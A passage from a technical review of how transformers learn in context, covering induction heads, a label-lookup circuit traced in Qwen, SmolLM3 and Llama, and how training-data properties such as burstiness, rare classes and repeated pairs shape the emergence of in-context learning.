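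Olsson and colleagues also proposed a broader hypothesis, that induction heads match things that are similar in meaning or role as well as identical tokens. This is harder to rule out because Yin and Steinhardt's induction score uses random tokens, so it would miss a head that matches only abstract patterns.

Some function vector heads may do that. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes tests on Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, with rules such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Earlier work found that function vector heads largely overlap with "symbolic induction heads", which apply induction to an item's role in a pattern. Adding a function vector to prompts with no demonstrations raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. With the vector added, accuracy was still 65% after the researchers switched off seven symbolic induction heads. On ABB,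 where the third item repeats the second, the vector raised accuracy from 11% to 89%, and it stayed there without those heads. The function vector can replace much of what those heads supply, which suggests that the vector and the heads carry similar information.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that compact task codes form in large models and also in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data. Researchers could therefore study how these codes arise while controlling the training data.

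## A label-lookup circuit found in pretrained models and regrown in a small one

Ablating induction heads or function vector heads shows that a model needs them, but not how it gets from its demonstrations to an answer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced most of that process for one simple task in three pretrained models. They then trained a small transformer on an artificial version of the task and looked for the same parts in it.

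### Storing each demonstration at its label

The task is to sort sentences into two classes with arbitrary labels. A short prompt could look like this (the sentences are invented):

```
The waiter ignored us all night -> bar
A lovely walk by the lake -> foo
The room smelled of damp -> bar
My favourite concert this year -> foo
The train was late again ->
```

The right continuation is "bar". Nothing in ordinary text links "bar" with complaints, so the model has to get the link from the prompt. Gao and Gao worked mostly with Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers with 32 heads each, and used up to 12 demonstrations. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus the log-probability of the other. At a margin of 2 nats, the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

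In Gao and Gao's account, each label token works like an entry in a lookup table. Its key vector identifies the class of the sentence before it, and its value vector identifies the label. Attention heads compare the key with a query vector from the current position and copy the value. In the example, the key of the first "bar" identifies the class "complaint".

They separated keys from values by patching. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt lowered the margin by 7.18 nats. Patching only the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 from the swapped prompt into the original reproduced 86% of this drop. Keeping the labels but replacing one sentence with one from the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. This time the change acted through the keys. In the eight heads that best distinguished the classes, the new keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while the new values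 raised it by 0.10. A different sentence from the same class changed the margin by only +0.08 nats, so the wording hardly matters if the class stays the same.

About twenty "writer" heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from each label token back to the sentence it labels and add the class to the label token's internal state. These heads can only pass on a class the model already represents. For instance, Qwen never learned to sort words by their third letter, no matter how many demonstrations it was given. On a similar task the model also failed, adding the missing class information by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%.

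### Looking up the answer

At the final arrow, about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored keys and copy the matching labels. They work like the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described, but match a class instead of a token.

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a reader that finds no match still has to attend to something. In these models it attends to the first position in the prompt, called the attention sink. Suppose there are N demonstrations, n of them from the query's class. Let L be a reader's score for a matching label and S its score for the sink, both measured relative to a non-matching label, and let r stand for all other positions. The share of attention that goes to matching labels is

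n·e^L / ( n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S )

With the invented values N = 4, n = 2, L = 2, S = 4 and r = 0, the matching labels get about 21% of the attention. If S falls to 1, they get 76%.

Qwen seems to control its readers in roughly this way. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels, and later heads combine this information into a single direction in the residual stream at the final arrow. Gao and Gao call this signal the gate. When they added the gate to prompts with no repeated labels, S fell relative to L by 1.75 to 3.65 in three strong readers. The gate helps explain why Qwen gave the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, but 60–80% with two and 96% with six.

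The evidence for the gate has gaps. Ablating the sixteen early heads moved the signal only about halfway to its value on prompts without repeats, and the source of the other half is unknown. Only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passed through the queries of the twenty readers that Gao and Gao tested.

Another 24 heads, the "brakes", push against the label that appeared most recently. Removing them nearly triples the margin, but the model then favours whichever label came last. These are the main results for groups of heads on prompts with 12 demonstrations, where Qwen's normal margin is about 0.7 nats:

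| Intervention | Change in margin | Same intervention on random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Ablate 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Insert the outputs of two heads that encode the query's class, taken from a prompt with a query of the other class | −0.53 | Less than 0.05 in either direction |

Removing twenty reader heads eliminates roughly the whole margin, but no single one accounts for more than 0.09 nats, so a search for one responsible head would have missed them.

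Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough. At the final arrow, they replaced the output of every other head with a reference value and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. With 79 heads, the model kept about 60% of its margin. With 189, about a sixth of the total, its margin was larger than normal because the replaced heads had, on balance, been suppressing the answer. The 189 heads can therefore read the stored labels without the other heads, though they do not reproduce the model's usual confidence. The test does not show how the model stores the labels.

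### Two other model families

Gao and Gao repeated the experiments on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Labels again depended on values, and sentence classes depended on keys. They also changed the class of one sentence in a prompt and copied only the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original. This reproduced about 60% of the change in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. In both new models, adding the model's own gate signal to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin.

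Other parts of the account did not carry over:

- In SmolLM3 and Llama, ablating the heads that detect repeats moved the gate signal in the predicted direction, but the margin did not change as predicted. Only Qwen's behaviour supports that link.
- Llama's gate is much weaker. It gave one of the labels on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.
- In Qwen and SmolLM3, later layers relay much of what the readers collect. Llama's readers seem to affect the output directly.
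- Two heads supply 40% of the effect of the query's class in Qwen. The other two models spread this job over many heads.

The attention formula also failed on longer prompts. Gao and Gao fitted its constants to prompts with 12 demonstrations. With 18 demonstrations, it overestimated the attention to matching labels in both Qwen and Llama. Each head's total attention to matching labels is nearly fixed, so extra demonstrations mostly spread it across more labels.

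A result counted as replicated if it had the same sign and clearly exceeded its control, even if its size differed by a factor of three. By that standard, the storage and lookup steps replicate well, but the details of the gate vary between models.

### Growing the circuit from scratch

For the small-model test, Gao and Gao trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million weights. Each "sentence" consisted of three artificial words that shared exactly one of eight hidden classes. Each prompt had two to six demonstrations, and the labels were redrawn from 32 tokens for each prompt so that the model could not memorise which label went with which class.

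Gao and Gao first trained the small models on two kinds of data, one in which labels always repeated and one in which they repeated in half of the prompts. All six runs learned the task, with margins near 10 nats. Replacing the internal state at a label token, in the layers where writers act, changed the margin by 7 to 11 nats, and one or two heads in the last layer read the stored information. This is good evidence that the small models store information at the label tokens and look it up later, but it is less detailed than the evidence from Qwen because replacing the whole state does not separate keys from values. Gao and Gao report no test for brakes in the small models.

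None of the six runs developed a gate. The models did equally well with and without repeated labels, and no direction in their internal states reliably distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Gao and Gao attribute this to the training data, in which copying the matching label was always correct, so being able to suppress copying would not have improved a model's predictions.

Gao and Gao then changed the training data so that copying a label gave the correct answer only when labels repeated. In prompts without repeats, the correct answer was now a random label that did not appear in the demonstrations. Four of five runs learned the task, and in all four the margin was now much larger with repeated labels (8.7 to 9.1 nats) than without (1.8 to 2.3). To check that the new internal signal caused this difference, they added or removed it. In one run, removing it cut the margin on prompts with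 repeats from 9.1 to 0.7, while a random change of the same size left it at 7.0. Three of the four runs responded clearly to adding the signal, removing it, or both. The fourth, which had trained for half as long, responded little more than it did to random changes.

A toy task can therefore reveal the parts that the task requires but miss parts that a language model needs only because it also handles other text. Most sentences on the web do not call for copying an earlier label, so a language model that always copied would often be wrong. A researcher who studied only the first six runs would have found the lookup and concluded that in-context classification needs no gate.

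The small models also don't show how widely a large model distributes the work across heads. No head in Qwen contributes more than 0.2 nats directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads, whereas one or two are strong enough in the small model. Differences in head strength don't fully explain this, because when Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers in Qwen and amplified the other three, they recovered only part of the loss.

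The third kind of training data shows that penalising needless copying is enough to produce a gate in a small model. Whether Qwen's gate arose for the same reason is unknown, because nobody has varied this penalty in language pretraining. Gao and Gao designed this condition after the first two had failed to produce a gate, so it tests their explanation well but was not part of their original prediction.

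### Flipped labels from 0.6 to 8 billion weights

Gao and Gao used the circuit to examine Wei and colleagues' result that large models follow flipped labels more readily than small ones. They tested four Qwen3 models on tasks such as labeling sentences "animal" or "food" according to their topic. Each prompt had one version with the ordinary labels and one with the labels swapped.

Each of the two margins can be split into a part R that follows the demonstrations and a part P that follows the meaning of the words. With ordinary labels, both parts favour the right answer, so the margin is R + P. With flipped labels, they favour opposite answers, and the margin is R − P.

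| Nats | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with ordinary labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| R, from the demonstrations | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P, from word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Total effect of readers | 2.08 | 2.60 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
| Total suppression of word meaning by brakes | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

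The smallest model follows the demonstrations and the words' meaning about equally, while the largest clearly favours the demonstrations. All four sizes have readers, brakes and a working gate, so the change in behaviour does not require a component that only large models have. This is encouraging for research on small models.

It is less clear which component drives the change. Gao and Gao emphasise the brakes because they suppress word meaning more as the flipped-label margin rises. But the total effect of the readers also rises at every step, and four models from one family are not enough to separate the two explanations. A more direct test would be to strengthen the brakes in the smallest model and see whether it starts to follow flipped labels.

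Instruction tuning did not change the relative sizes of R and P much. Both were about two and a half times as large in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B as in the base model.

### Earlier circuits for classification

The lookup closely resembles a circuit from a much simpler model. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a network with two single-head attention layers followed by a small classifier. Each prompt contained eight items with their labels, then a new item to label. The items were vectors of random numbers, nearly identical within each class. Training produced an induction circuit, in which the first layer copies each item into a separate part of the internal state of the label after it. The second layer then finds the label whose stored item matches the new one and passes that label to the classifier.

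The first layer corresponds to Gao and Gao's writers and the second to their readers. Reddy warned that larger models might use other mechanisms, but the basic design transfers on this kind of task.

The toy version leaves out some of the processing a language model has to do, though. Reddy's items arrive as vectors that already show their class, while a language model first has to infer from several words that a sentence is a complaint. Reddy's simplest version of the circuit also compares the new item directly with the stored ones. In Qwen, the directions that encode class in the query and in the keys are almost unrelated, so the readers' weights have to map one to the other.

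Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) had already looked for such a circuit in Llama 3 and Falcon models in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. They argued that synthetic studies show only what transformers could do, partly because the inputs are easy to separate. In their account, the model first collects the meaning of each text at the token just before its label, usually a colon. It then copies that meaning to the label token, and finally retrieves the labels whose texts resemble the query.

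They tested each step in Llama 3 8B by cutting the attention links that step needs. With four demonstrations, the model averaged 68.6% over six datasets. Cutting the links from the demonstrations' labels to the query lowered the average by 10.2 percentage points, while cutting the same number of random links had almost no effect. Removing the demonstrations lowered it by 17.9 points, so over 40% of their benefit must have come through other routes.

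Cutting the links from the colons to the labels reduced performance by only 3.4 points. Gao and Gao's results suggest this may be because the writers attend directly from the label token to the words of the sentence, so they do not need the colon to relay information. Gao and Gao's main additions to this earlier account are the separation of keys from values, the gate, and the brakes.

### Tasks that work without a lookup

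Gao and Gao's detailed account covers tasks with two classes, short sentences, labels of about one token and at most 12 demonstrations. Their three main models have 3 to 4 billion weights, and the largest model they tested has 8 billion. Within these limits they found no step that resembles gradient descent. But there is little need for one in this task, because the model only has to match labels to classes it can already distinguish. Numeric regression requires a model to estimate a quantity, and their results do not show how it does that.

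A lookup would also fail on few-shot tasks whose answer appears in no demonstration, such as naming a new country's capital. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied five tasks of this general kind in Gemma-2 2B. They first kept only the links that let the model read each demonstration separately and combine the results at the end. They replaced the information on every other link with information from a prompt of random words. Then they restored some of the links between demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, accuracy was:

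| Task | Whole model | Demonstrations read separately | Some links between demonstrations restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalise a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Copy a word | 100% | 96% | 96% |

On some tasks, Gemma uses earlier demonstrations to interpret later ones. This matters more when examples are ambiguous, such as "put → put", which could illustrate either the past tense or copying. When seven of the ten verbs were ambiguous in this way, the whole model was still right 95% of the time, but accuracy was only 56% when each demonstration was processed separately.

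Bakalova and colleagues also tested whether the final step picks out demonstrations that resemble the query. They replaced the final step's keys or queries with ones from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy hardly changed. On these tasks, Gemma seems to gather information about the task from all the demonstrations, as function vector heads do, rather than selecting the closest match. The result probably differs from Qwen's because Gao and Gao's prompts always include a demonstration of the query's class with the right label, while in most of Bakalova and colleagues' tasks the answer doesn't appear in the demonstrations.

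Small regression transformers behaved similarly in one respect. Bakalova and colleagues trained some without links between demonstrations, and the shallower ones did clearly worse than normal ones. Letting each output attend to earlier outputs closed most or all of the gap.

Both ways of using a prompt can arise in the same toy setting. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains with ten symbols. Models trained on a large set of chains developed an induction head that found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaged what had followed them. Those trained on a small set developed what the researchers call a task recognition head, which averages information about all neighbouring pairs of symbols into one vector that identifies the chain. An MLP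 then uses this vector and the current symbol to predict the next symbol. Inserting the vector from one chain's sequence into another's made the model predict according to the first chain.

The switch came at about 94 chains, a threshold that depended on which mechanism formed first. Slowing the induction head's training roughly doubled the threshold, and telling the model which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold. Models trained on somewhat more than 94 chains formed an induction head first but later turned to memorising. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this later change stops happening at around 7,000 chains, where the model can no longer store them all.

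Qwen's readers resemble the first mechanism, because they search for a match, and Gemma's final step resembles the second, because it pools evidence from the whole prompt. Gemma may still do more than recognise tasks it has memorised, because a simplified version of the pooling mechanism also predicted new chains well when it had a large enough vector and was trained on enough different chains. In the toy models, the mechanism used depended on the number of chains, whereas in the pretrained models the kind of task seems to matter. Running both kinds of task through one language model would show whether it contains both mechanisms and switches between them.

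## Which properties of training data produce in-context learning

Gao and Gao's small transformers developed a gate only when their training data penalised needless copying. Training data may also determine whether a model learns from its prompt at all. Chan and colleagues tested this by varying the training data for their character-labelling task, in which a transformer sees eight labelled characters and can label a ninth either from memory or by matching it to one of the eight.

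### Clustered, rare and ambiguous items

They took four properties from natural language and built each into the training sequences:

| Property | Example in text | How they varied it | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burstiness | A surname fills one article and is absent from most others | Share of sequences in which the query's class appeared three times among the eight pairs | Increased |
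| Many rare classes | Most words are rare | 100 to 12,800 classes of character | Increased |
| Several labels per class | "Bank" has more than one meaning | Gave each class several possible labels, but only one within any sequence | Increased |
| Variation within a class | People describe the same thing in different words | From one fixed image per class to drawings by 20 people | Tended to increase |

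Each change makes memorising less useful or the prompt more useful. In a bursty sequence, the query's class appeared three times, so the model could copy the label from an earlier example. A second class also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label would not work. In the other sequences, the eight pairs were drawn at random from the whole set. With 1,600 classes, the query's class was among them only about 0.5% of the time, so the model almost always had to rely on its weights. If a class had, say, five possible labels, memorising would give the right one only about a fifth of the time, while an earlier example of that class in the same sequence would always give it.

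Bursty data produced in-context learning only when it had many classes. When 90% of sequences were bursty, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. This is partly because each class appears less often when there are more of them, so the model has fewer chances to memorise it. But memorising was slower with 1,600 classes even after the same number of exposures to each.

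Up to this point, all classes had been equally common, and no model was good at both kinds of learning. Chan and colleagues then made the frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the class of rank x has a probability proportional to

1 / x^α

With α = 0, all classes are equally common, and the models learned from the prompt but memorised nothing. With α = 3, the three most common classes make up 97% of the data, and in-context learning disappeared. At α = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, the models did both. The ten most common of the 12,800 classes make up about 29% of the data at that value, enough for a model to memorise them, while the rarest each appear about once in 128,000 draws. Skew therefore allows a model to memorise common items while training on the rare ones still favours using the prompt, but it does not promote in-context learning by itself.

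The result at α = 1 depends partly on the scoring, which considered only the two labels in the prompt. When Chan and colleagues allowed every label, these models did worse because they often chose labels that were not in the prompt.

According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), later work on toy transformers similarly found that in-context learning takes much longer to appear, or never does, without many rare tokens, burstiness and variation within classes. But text has no labelled classes, and Chan and colleagues trained their models to predict only the ninth label, not every next token.

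### Repeated word pairs

In text, the simplest kind of burstiness is a pair of tokens that occurs more than once, such as "Mrs Dursley". Induction heads predict the second token of such a pair, so repeated pairs should encourage them to form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested this in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* by training models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text each.

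One experiment varied the share of short chunks of text that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the highest prefix-matching score of any head rose faster and ended higher. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. The amount of repetition had no clear effect on when the score began to rise.

That starting point depended on the training settings. From 35 models, Aoyama and colleagues estimated the number of weight updates before induction heads begin to form:

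U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the number of sequences in each update reduces the number of updates before the heads form by about 23%, and doubling the length of the sequences reduces it by about 35%. Either change doubles the number of tokens in each update, so the heads form later when measured in tokens. The number of weights made no significant difference.

Six of the 35 were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The formula gives about 400 updates for these settings. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads at about step 1,000, which fits reasonably well because they examined only eight checkpoints and the formula marks the start of the rise. The Pythia models are good evidence that size hardly matters, but they are a weaker test of the formula because they all have the same B and C and were used to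 fit it.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. Both counts include the factor B × C, which varied by a factor of thousands, so the correlation was likely to be high regardless. Cross-validation is more informative. When they fitted the formula to 28 models, its predictions accounted for 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of updates for the other seven.

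Two other results seem to conflict with the formula. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that three models trained with different batch sizes all learned to copy from their context after about 38,000 updates. That paper measured a different ability, and Aoyama and colleagues also found that increasing the batch size beyond 128 made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer sequences delayed induction heads in a toy task. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar toy result and suggest that longer sequences make it harder to find the right earlier token. In text, longer sequences also provide more repeated pairs and more tokens per update, which can outweigh the added difficulty. In most of their models, longer sequences had the opposite effect from the one in the toy task.

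### How often repetition is a reliable guide

Aoyama and colleagues split repetition into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by a token that also followed an earlier occurrence. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine tokens are repeats (two of "the" and one of "cat"), so the frequency is 1/3. Only the last "the" is followed by a token that followed it before, "cat", so the reliability is also 1/3.

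To control both, they generated artificial sequences from the word-pair statistics of web text and trained 60 models on different combinations. Reliability mattered more. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, induction heads formed. With the values reversed, they did not, although the number of repeated pairs was the same. An induction head would be right nine times out of ten in the first case and once in ten in the second. The fitted boundary between success and failure is

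reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

This requires a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9. The boundary may not hold in natural text, for which Aoyama and colleagues suggest lower thresholds of 0.1 to 0.2 for frequency and 0.1 to 0.15 for reliability. Aoyama and colleagues imposed the chosen values only on the second half of each artificial sequence, so the figures are hard to compare.

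They also tested whether Zipf's law matters in fully artificial data, and found that the shape of the frequency distribution mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when token frequencies followed Zipf's law and tokens also fell into categories with similar continuations. With much more or much less repetition, neither property changed the result.

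Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the natural text that contributes most to induction heads. They estimated how much each training sample strengthened these heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models without the most influential samples or with extra copies of them. Removing at most 10% of the samples delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were repetitive XML, LaTeX or code, and one was a repeated meaningless string.

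The induction heads eventually became about equally strong in all these runs, so no small set of documents was essential. In-context learning improved or worsened with the heads. However, the models were small, and Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter most for few-shot accuracy at that size.

The billion-parameter model that learned few-shot tasks without any reward for copying repeated pairs is a better guide to larger models. Şahin and colleagues, who trained it, also checked that its loss of copying ability did not come simply from training on fewer tokens. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 93.5% for a model whose training ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

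In a stricter version, Şahin and colleagues also stopped rewarding the model for predicting near-copies, such as the same word with and without a leading space, which excluded 52.5% of all tokens. When no demonstration shared the query's answer, this model still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they differed significantly. Repetition therefore seems necessary for copying but not for few-shot learning in general, although the repeated text remained in the input. Adding more repetition doesn't reliably help either, as Sabry and Belz found with their copying exercises.

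### Phrases that share a template

Text also repeats itself more loosely. An article might say that a bakery "opens at seven" and, a few paragraphs later, that a pharmacy "closes at nine". Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, call such a pair a parallel structure and suggest that it works like two demonstrations of one task.

To find these pairs, they trained GPT-2 Small for one step on the earlier phrase and measured how much the log-probability of the later phrase's last token increased. For example, if training on "opens at seven" raised the probability of "nine" after "closes at" from 5% to 6% (invented figures), the score would be ln(6/5), or about 0.18. To save computation, they trained on 128 earlier phrases at once, which gave scores that correlated at 0.71 with the exact ones.

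They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token in the highest-scoring pairs and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. For comparison, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens, or tokens that depended on distant context without forming a parallel structure. They tested the models on nine tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word, with 64 to 128 demonstrations. These are the average scores in percentage points above guessing for the three larger models:

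| Training text | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Random tokens replaced | 34.9 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Tokens with other long-range dependence replaced | 28.1 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Parallel structures disrupted | 16.7 | 24.3 | 24.0 |

Across all four model sizes, disrupting parallel structures reduced the scores by 51% on average, compared with 1.5% for random replacement. The relative drop was smaller in the two largest models, at just under 40%.

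Exact repetition accounts for only part of this effect. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues left intact any pair of phrases that ended in the same two tokens, the average drop was still 38%. Scores on the copying task fell by 82%, even though the text still contained all its exact repeats. The models could still learn the tasks from further training. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, those trained on disrupted parallel structures did about as well as those trained on random noise, so they had mainly lost the ability to learn a task from the prompt.

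This is the most direct test of a burstiness-like property on real text, but it does not show that parallel structures produce in-context learning in the first place. Chen, Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources to train models from scratch on the altered text, so they further trained GPT-2, which could already learn from its prompt. Ending a familiar template with a random word teaches such a model not to rely on templates. A model that had never seen those templates might behave differently.

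### Documents with many rare words

The other main property Chan and colleagues identified, a large number of rare classes, has weaker support in text. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) searched 2.5 million passages of 2,048 tokens from the training data of OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta. For each of six classification tasks, they selected at most 2,000 passages that would change the model's weights in much the same direction as training on few-shot prompts would.

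Training for one more pass on the selected passages helped more than training on random passages on four of the six tasks they were chosen for. Accuracy on spam detection was 64.7% with the selected passages and 46.6% with random ones, and on film reviews 83.2% and 75.9%. Without demonstrations in the prompt, the selected passages did not help on most tasks, so they seem to have improved the model's use of demonstrations. These results suggest that a small amount of text can have a large effect on a trained model, as *From Copying to Composition* also reports for its synthetic definition documents.

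Han and colleagues then found that the selected passages were no closer in subject to the test tasks than random passages were. The selected passages had less skewed word frequencies and more rare tokens, which fits Chan and colleagues' result for rare classes. But passages with flatter word frequencies tend to repeat their tokens less, which seems to be evidence against burstiness as a source of in-context learning. Distant context in the selected passages was also less helpful for predicting the next token. Han and colleagues suggest that such passages contain distracting material and so train a model to pick out the relevant parts.

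They describe these comparisons as mainly correlational because they never added or removed rare words while keeping the rest of a text the same. The passages that improve a trained model may also differ from those that first gave it the ability to learn in context.

### Blogs, news and encyclopedias

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, did train language models from scratch on different kinds of text. They used parts of the mostly Korean corpus behind HyperCLOVA, a model from the company Naver, to train models with 1.3 billion weights. These are some of their few-shot scores:

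| Training text | Tokens in corpus | Film reviews judged correctly | Reading questions answered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 150 billion | 84.6% | 56.2% |
| Blogs | 150 billion | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| Online communities | 82.5 billion | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| News | 73.1 billion | 50.7% | 0.1% |
| Question-and-answer site | 27 billion | 54.7% | 4.9% |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 billion | 53.8% | 0.7% |
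| Question-and-answer site and encyclopedias | 28.7 billion | 59.2% | 42.1% |
| Online communities and news | 150 billion | 54.2% | 9.0% |

Guessing gives about 50% on the film reviews. Cutting the blogs to 27 billion tokens reduced the reading score to 10.9%, so the amount of text matters. But the amount cannot explain why encyclopedias and a question-and-answer site worked much better together than separately, or why combining communities and news had no such benefit.

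Training on text about a task's subject did not ensure few-shot learning either. At sorting news headlines by topic, the model trained on news scored 48.0 out of 100 without demonstrations and only 14.4 with 70 demonstrations. Low loss on held-out text also did not reliably predict few-shot learning. Among the models trained on a single source, the one trained on online-community text had the second-lowest loss but hardly learned from demonstrations.

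Shin and colleagues produced these large differences by changing the training data. However, blogs and news differ in style, vocabulary, repetition and range of subjects, so the experiment shows that the source of the text matters but not which property is responsible.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation. If each document has its own consistent statistics, the early part reveals what kind of document it is, and a model has to adapt to that information to predict the rest well. Corpora might then differ in how much they give a model to adapt to. The experiments used synthetic data and measured how loss falls with more context, so they do not explain why Shin and colleagues' news model failed at few-shot tasks.

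### Finding the toy properties in a web corpus

The evidence from real text is uneven:

| Property in the image task | Closest equivalent tested in text | Evidence from real text |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness | Repeated token pairs | Intervention: they promote induction heads and copying, but other few-shot learning can develop without a reward for copying them |
| Burstiness | Parallel structures | Intervention, but only in models that had already been trained |
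| Many rare classes | Rare tokens within a passage | Correlation |
| Skewed class frequencies | Zipf's law for tokens | No intervention; a small effect in artificial sequences |
| Several labels per class, variation within a class | None | No test, and no agreed measure |

The last row is the hardest to test because it is unclear what would count as a class in text. If every token is a class, "bank" is one class with several meanings, while "big" and "large" are two classes with nearly the same meaning. If classes are meanings, someone has to decide where one meaning ends and the next begins. Chan and colleagues did not face this problem because their handwritten characters were already sorted into classes.

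Even burstiness has no standard measure. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) counts repeated token sequences in windows of 2,048 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' measures of frequency and reliability also depend on exact matches, and they note that splitting words into smaller tokens produces more repeated pairs. The score for parallel structures depends on what GPT-2 Small can learn in one step. A long XML file would rank high on repeated pairs, while an essay that repeats one kind of comparison in different words might rank high only on parallel structures.

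## Whether the stages of learning match

Small transformers trained on artificial tasks often make little progress for a long time, then suddenly learn to use the prompt. For example, the small models in which Gao and Gao reproduced their label lookup learned the task abruptly between 8,000 and 30,000 training steps. If language models go through the same stages, small models could help predict which abilities appear first and how suddenly.

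### Why small models learn suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model had to find the matching character and copy its label, as an induction head does.

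The model soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the prompt, which gives 50% accuracy, and then stopped improving. After this plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues explain such plateaus with a model in which success depends on a product. In a simplified version, training has to bring three numbers a, b and c to 1, and the loss is

½ (1 − abc)²

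Gradient descent then increases a at a rate of (1 − abc) · bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, because increasing a barely lowers the loss while b and c are small. If c starts at 1 instead, the rate is about 0.1. If b and c both start at 1, the rate is 0.9, and the loss falls smoothly with no plateau.

To look for such factors in a real network, they used a method they call clamping. They fixed part of the network's computation at its correct result throughout training and let the rest learn. In a model with one active head in its second layer, they found three sub-circuits that behave like a, b and c:

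- **Previous token:** a first-layer head copies information about each character to the label after it.
- **Matching:** the induction head uses this information to find the label of the matching character.
- **Copying:** the induction head passes that label to the output.

| Sub-circuits fixed from the start | How the loss falls |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
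| Previous token | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous token and copying | Almost smoothly |
| Previous token and matching | Smoothly |

The sudden drop thus needs at least two unfinished sub-circuits that depend on each other. Singh and colleagues intervened during training, which gives stronger evidence than watching the parts appear together. The dependence also explains some effects of the data. Using more kinds of character delayed the drop by slowing matching, while more labels delayed it by slowing copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they did not test this.

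### The jump in models trained on text

Olsson and colleagues found a similar jump in language models. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and the token-loss difference rose sharply. Most of the final difference came from this period, which coincided with a bump in the training loss. The pattern held in models with up to 13 billion weights, so this kind of abrupt change transfers well.

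It is less certain that the cause is the same, because Singh and colleagues clamped only small models trained on characters. In the closest test on text, Olsson and colleagues changed the attention keys, which removed the need for the previous-token sub-circuit. In-context learning then appeared earlier, as the product explanation predicts.

The sudden rise in the token-loss difference is also only one stage of in-context learning. Function vector heads, many of which start out as induction heads, appear much later and matter more for few-shot accuracy in large models. The rise therefore does not show that few-shot learning arrives all at once.

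### Starting a task and continuing it

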